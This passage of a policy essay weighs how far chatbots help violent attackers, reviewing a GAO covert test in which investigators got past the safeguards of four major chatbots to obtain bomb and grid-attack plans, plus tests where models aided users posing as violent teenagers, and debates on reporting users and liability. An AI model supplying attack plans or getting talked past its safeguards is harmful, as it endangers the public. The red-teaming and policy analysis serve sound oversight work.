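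Gupta and colleagues also tested separately whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one. The second test is closer to the Palm Springs case, where Park already had the main chemical. Researchers could run the same exercise for conventional explosives without anyone building a bomb, and could recruit hobbyists with relevant skills as well as novices. The results would still be experts' estimates of whether a plan would work.

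## What AI companies and governments should do

Companies and governments have to choose policies before anyone knows how much chatbots help attackers. Companies can make chatbots refuse more requests, or watch for dangerous users and report them to the police. Governments can hold developers liable when a user hurts someone. One reason to limit such measures is that nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about fertiliser or fireworks means no harm.

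### Refusing more requests

Refusals and filters act before anyone gets hurt, and they inconvenience few people if developers target them well. Few people have a good reason to ask a chatbot how to set off an explosive. ChatGPT refused only that question when the Las Vegas Review-Journal gave it Livelsberger's 22 questions. A developer could block a few more questions of that kind without affecting many users.

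Many of Livelsberger's questions were about ordinary products and laws. A filter strict enough to block his question about whether fireworks were legal in Arizona would also block a family planning a Fourth of July party, and he could have found the answer elsewhere in minutes. Refusals make more sense for narrow technical help, but they have to hold up against someone who keeps trying.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

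The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested this in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. It released the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It took the four most-used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The results label the platforms A to D, so readers cannot tell which one gave which answers.

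All four produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. Two planned vehicle bombings in major US cities, one at a hotel and one at a convention centre, and suggested an exact date and time. The other two chose electrical substations, one for a drone attack and one for an attack with firearms. Every platform's safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators overcame them every time.

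GAO then checked whether the plans would work. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies, located the suggested materials and visited suggested sites. They built nothing and could not verify every step. GAO counted information as viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it, which is a lower standard than showing that an attack would succeed.

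*Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports errors in the plans. One put roads in the wrong place, and in another case high walls would have made the targets difficult to see. An attacker who visited the site would probably notice such mistakes. Errors in the bomb-making information would have mattered more, but GAO's Kevin Walsh said experts had confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes him as concluding that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them".

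The four companies replied in letters that GAO printed with its findings:

- Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepted that testers who are determined enough can obtain harmful material from a chatbot. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify GAO's results, and it objected to the comparison between models. It also said it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail.
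- Google said GAO had tested earlier models and that it continues to improve them.
- OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and referred to "the work that remains".
- SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each release.

All four developers said they had improved their products since the spring. That is plausible, because they update their models often, but GAO would have to repeat the test to find out whether the improvements were enough.

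### Determined investigators and ordinary attackers

OpenAI also wrote in its letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. Walsh described what was probably the same review. He said one company told GAO that about a third of the answers to more than 300 prompts were harmless, a third were refusals and the rest steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh was unimpressed: "We got the nefarious information that we were after."

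OpenAI and Walsh can both be right. If each response independently had a 1% chance of revealing something it should not, someone who sent 325 prompts would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one such response, while someone who sent 22, as Livelsberger did, would have about a 20% chance. Real failures are not independent, and one bad answer does not amount to a plan, but the calculation shows how much sending more prompts can raise the risk.

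GAO's investigators were unusually persistent. Their job was to make the safeguards fail, and they allowed themselves up to 24 working hours on each platform. They could ask experts which answers were sound, and they had no reason to fear the police. An ordinary attacker might give up after a refusal or fail to notice a dangerous mistake. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators ran the experiment only once on each platform, so the results cannot show how often even they would succeed.

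Some attackers would get as far as GAO did, however. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI, and GAO described their methods as common ones. Park and Bartkus also had far more than 12 hours, since prosecutors say their plot lasted more than a year. The test is good evidence that a patient person could get a plan from these products in spring 2026, but weak evidence of how much a chatbot helps compared with working without one. GAO says the platforms turned existing information into plans in hours "rather than weeks or months", but all four of its tests used a chatbot, so it did not measure how long the work takes without one.

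### Tests without persistence

Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models by asking each question once, with no follow-up. The models fully refused 57% of the requests. For another 15%, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Counting those responses as refusals would have raised the refusal rate to 72%.

*Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation's own article on the results, reports that 23 of the 27 models were open-weight. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run such models, and the developer cannot recall them. The overall figures are therefore better evidence about downloadable models than about the four products GAO tested.

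In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a third test, *Killer Apps*, with CNN. Its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and asked ten chatbots about school shootings, bombings of synagogues and other attacks. Eight of the chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses, and their advice included "locations to target" and "weapons to use", according to Taipei Times (2026).

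The researchers had planted clues to the boys' intentions, such as racist remarks, that a careful chatbot could have treated as warning signs. ASIS International reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes the results of *Killer Apps* as alarming but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The results are also poor evidence that chatbots make attackers more capable, because a teenager could find much of this advice elsewhere. *Killer Apps* is more useful as a test of whether a chatbot responds to obvious signs that a user is dangerous.

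Claude was among the safest models in both of these tests, but GAO still obtained an attack plan from it. Better refusals can therefore turn away casual users without stopping persistent ones. They are still worth having because the products differ widely, and the least safe could improve a great deal by copying the safest.

Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test for terrorist misuse as a separate category before releasing a model. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, the US government's pre-release testing agreements with the major AI labs cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A model could pass all of those tests and still help someone build a conventional bomb like those in the 2025 cases.

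### When to tell the police

Monitoring can still help after a chatbot fails to refuse a dangerous request. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the GAO investigators' account only after testing had ended. The investigators had their plan by then, but a real attacker would still have needed to gather materials, which would have given the police time to act.

The Palm Springs case is a good argument for reporting users. Bartkus asked a chatbot about powerful explosions nearly four months before the bombing, and the FBI had never heard of him. If agents had visited his garage that February, they might have found the chemicals. Livelsberger would have been harder to stop, because he asked his questions only five days before the Las Vegas explosion and many of them were about lawful purchases.

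The February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, turned the question of when AI companies should alert the police into a public dispute. OpenAI's staff had flagged the attacker's account for use linked to potential violence, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's summary in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. The company banned the account months before the shooting but did not alert the police.

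Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* reports, apparently about the same case, that OpenAI stayed silent despite its safety team's recommendations. If that account is right, the company's monitoring detected the danger, but the company chose the wrong response. Banning a dangerous user without telling anyone may make matters worse, because the company can no longer see what that person is planning.

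Deciding when to report a user is difficult. A company that waits until a user mentions a target and a date will miss people who ask questions months before an attack, as Bartkus did. But if it reports every alarming question, most of the people it reports will be innocent. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning attacks, and a monitoring system catches all ten while wrongly flagging one in every 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, or a thousand for every plotter.

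Trained staff can rule out most of the false alarms, but only by reading private conversations. Users often tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and people with violent thoughts may stop looking for help if they expect to be reported to the police. Companies could reduce this harm by reporting only users who combine signs of violent intent with practical steps, such as asking how to obtain materials. They would still catch some plots early, without reporting novelists for writing about violence or chemistry students for asking about dangerous substances.

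In a post of 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had referred users to law enforcement more than 200 times in the third quarter, or just over two a day. It also announced new limits on information about violence and weapons and plans to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The number of referrals is hard to judge without knowing how many of those users were dangerous and how many dangerous users OpenAI missed.

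Anthropic also disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help, ABC News reports. Such disclosures can warn other companies and governments, but they do not settle when a company should give the police a user's name.

### Making developers liable

Florida has taken legal action against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. Supporters of liability can argue that developers control the safeguards and profit from the product, so they should pay when they are careless. Lawsuits can also reveal facts that a criminal case does not. For example, nobody has publicly named the chatbot in the Palm Springs case, and a court could order its developer to hand over the logs.

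Causation is the main obstacle to suing AI companies over these attacks. In an American civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Claims over the chatbots used in the two 2025 bombings would probably fail that test. Even if chatbots helped attackers as much as the best estimate from the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, a claimant would lose a typical case, because most of the successful attacks would have succeeded without a chatbot.

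A claim that a company failed to warn the police avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the chatbot taught the attacker anything. The claimant would instead have to show that a warning would probably have prevented the attack. That could be easier where staff had already identified the user, as at Tumbler Ridge. But this kind of liability could punish companies for monitoring their users, since a company that doesn't monitor them won't find threats to report. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring a basic level of monitoring and protecting companies that report users in good faith.

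### Information that is available anyway

People who favour restraint can argue that all these measures burden millions of lawful users to keep a few from learning what they could find elsewhere. Park bought his first ammonium nitrate before ChatGPT existed. On this view, governments would do better to watch sales of explosive precursors, because attackers have to obtain those physically.

*Guardrails Under Test* argues that a manual available online is very different from a program that rewrites it, adds technical detail and coaches the reader. Tech Against Terrorism tested this by comparing the models' answers with what a competent person could gather from web searches in a similar time. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information. This is a serious reply to the claim that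 chatbots only repeat what is already available. However, because one such answer was enough for a model to be counted, the figure does not show how often a user would get one.

Strict rules for popular chatbots could also send attackers to models that no company monitors. The two models that Tech Against Terrorism tested without safety controls complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The organisation does not want to ban open-weight models, but it wants governments to track the circulation of versions whose safety controls have been removed. Safeguards on mainstream chatbots would still be useful, because Livelsberger used ChatGPT and apparently did not look for a less restricted model.

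The case against restricting chatbots' answers is strongest for questions about shopping and the law, and weakest for detailed help with explosives. Governments can regulate both chatbots and the chemicals used to make explosives, but the Palm Springs evidence more directly supports regulating the chemicals, because the charge against Park rested on those he had supplied.

### Congress and California

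In November 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act by voice vote. The bill, sponsored by the Texas Republican August Pfluger, would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess the threat from terrorists' use of generative AI each year. Pfluger said the aim was to stop terrorists using AI "to recruit, train, and inspire attacks on US soil".

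Speaker Mike Johnson linked the bill to the New Orleans attack on New Year's Day 2025, which killed 14 people and which he blamed on terrorist propaganda, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). The Las Vegas bombing the same day did involve a chatbot, but it killed only the attacker, so New Orleans was the more powerful example for a politician.

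In March 2026 Pfluger asked GAO to review how AI had changed terrorists' abilities. Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026) quotes his warning that the challenges of countering these threats "are not well understood". In the letter, Pfluger (2026) stressed propaganda, recruitment, and AI agents that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. GAO had already begun work on its covert test in December 2025, at Hassan's request.

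Hassan is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027, and she has promised that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks. She argues that unless Congress acts, it is "a question of when — not if" someone uses AI to carry out a major attack. In both Mascaro's and FedScoop's coverage, she relies on GAO's results rather than on the bombings the FBI investigated.

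People who argue publicly for these measures rarely cite the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings. Florida acted in response to a shooting, and the dispute about reporting users began with the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bombings are more relevant to the debate about explosives than either shooting is, but they killed no bystanders and left nobody to put on trial.

They also fall well outside California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers of advanced AI to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The two bombings injured 11 people in total.

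Even if a chatbot helped someone build a truck bomb that killed hundreds of people, the case would probably fall outside the law's definition. The definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not with conventional explosives. Its other categories involve a model that acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes human control. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.
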